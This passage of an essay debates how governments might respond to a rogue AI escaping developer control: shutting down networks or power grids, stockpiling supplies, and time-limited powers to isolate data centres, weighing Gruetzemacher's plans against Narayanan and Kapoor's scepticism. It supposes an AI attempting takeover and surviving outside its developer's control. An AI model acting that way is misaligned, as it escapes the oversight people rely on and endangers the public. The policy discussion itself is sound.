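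The response may be more disruptive than for any earlier escape. Livestock bans hurt farmers but left the telephones working. A network shutdown would stop services that hospitals, banks and responders depend on, and the harm would grow each day. As with the evacuation of nursing homes near Fukushima, the response could do more harm than the danger. Gruetzemacher wants governments to store food, secure medicine supplies and prepare backup power so that officials could order a shutdown without causing a disaster. He adds that these preparations might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, but this assumes the system would weigh such risks much as a government would.

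### Whether such plans are too speculative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic policies based on fear of superintelligence could do more harm than good if AI develops like earlier technologies. On this view, nobody can give a credible probability for a worldwide rogue AI, and governments should not claim extreme powers because of a hypothetical scenario. The history of emergencies supports this concern. Denmark, for example, ordered the killing of healthy mink herds without legal authority. Officials with the power to cut off a country's networks might use it against protesters, and a false alarm could set off the shutdown that people fear.

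The usual reply is that a government can plan for an emergency without claiming the power to act on every plan. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that because such scenarios are uncertain, policymakers should be aware of them and able to respond quickly. Officials who have no plan may improvise something worse, as when the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Legislators who write a law before an emergency can specify who decides, what evidence they need and when the measure ends.

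Much of the preparation would be useful even if a worldwide rogue AI never appears. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent "normal" AI accidents, each far smaller than a global catastrophe but costly in total. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems. Backup power and secure communications would help against AI accidents, storms and ordinary hackers. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the dispute, also favour this kind of resilience.

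They still disagree about the extreme measures, on which the sceptics have the better case so far. A power to isolate a particular data centre, with a time limit and court review, addresses incidents like those that have already happened. Advance permission to shut down a national power grid would need much stronger evidence that an AI system could survive outside its developer's control and that the shutdown would stop it.
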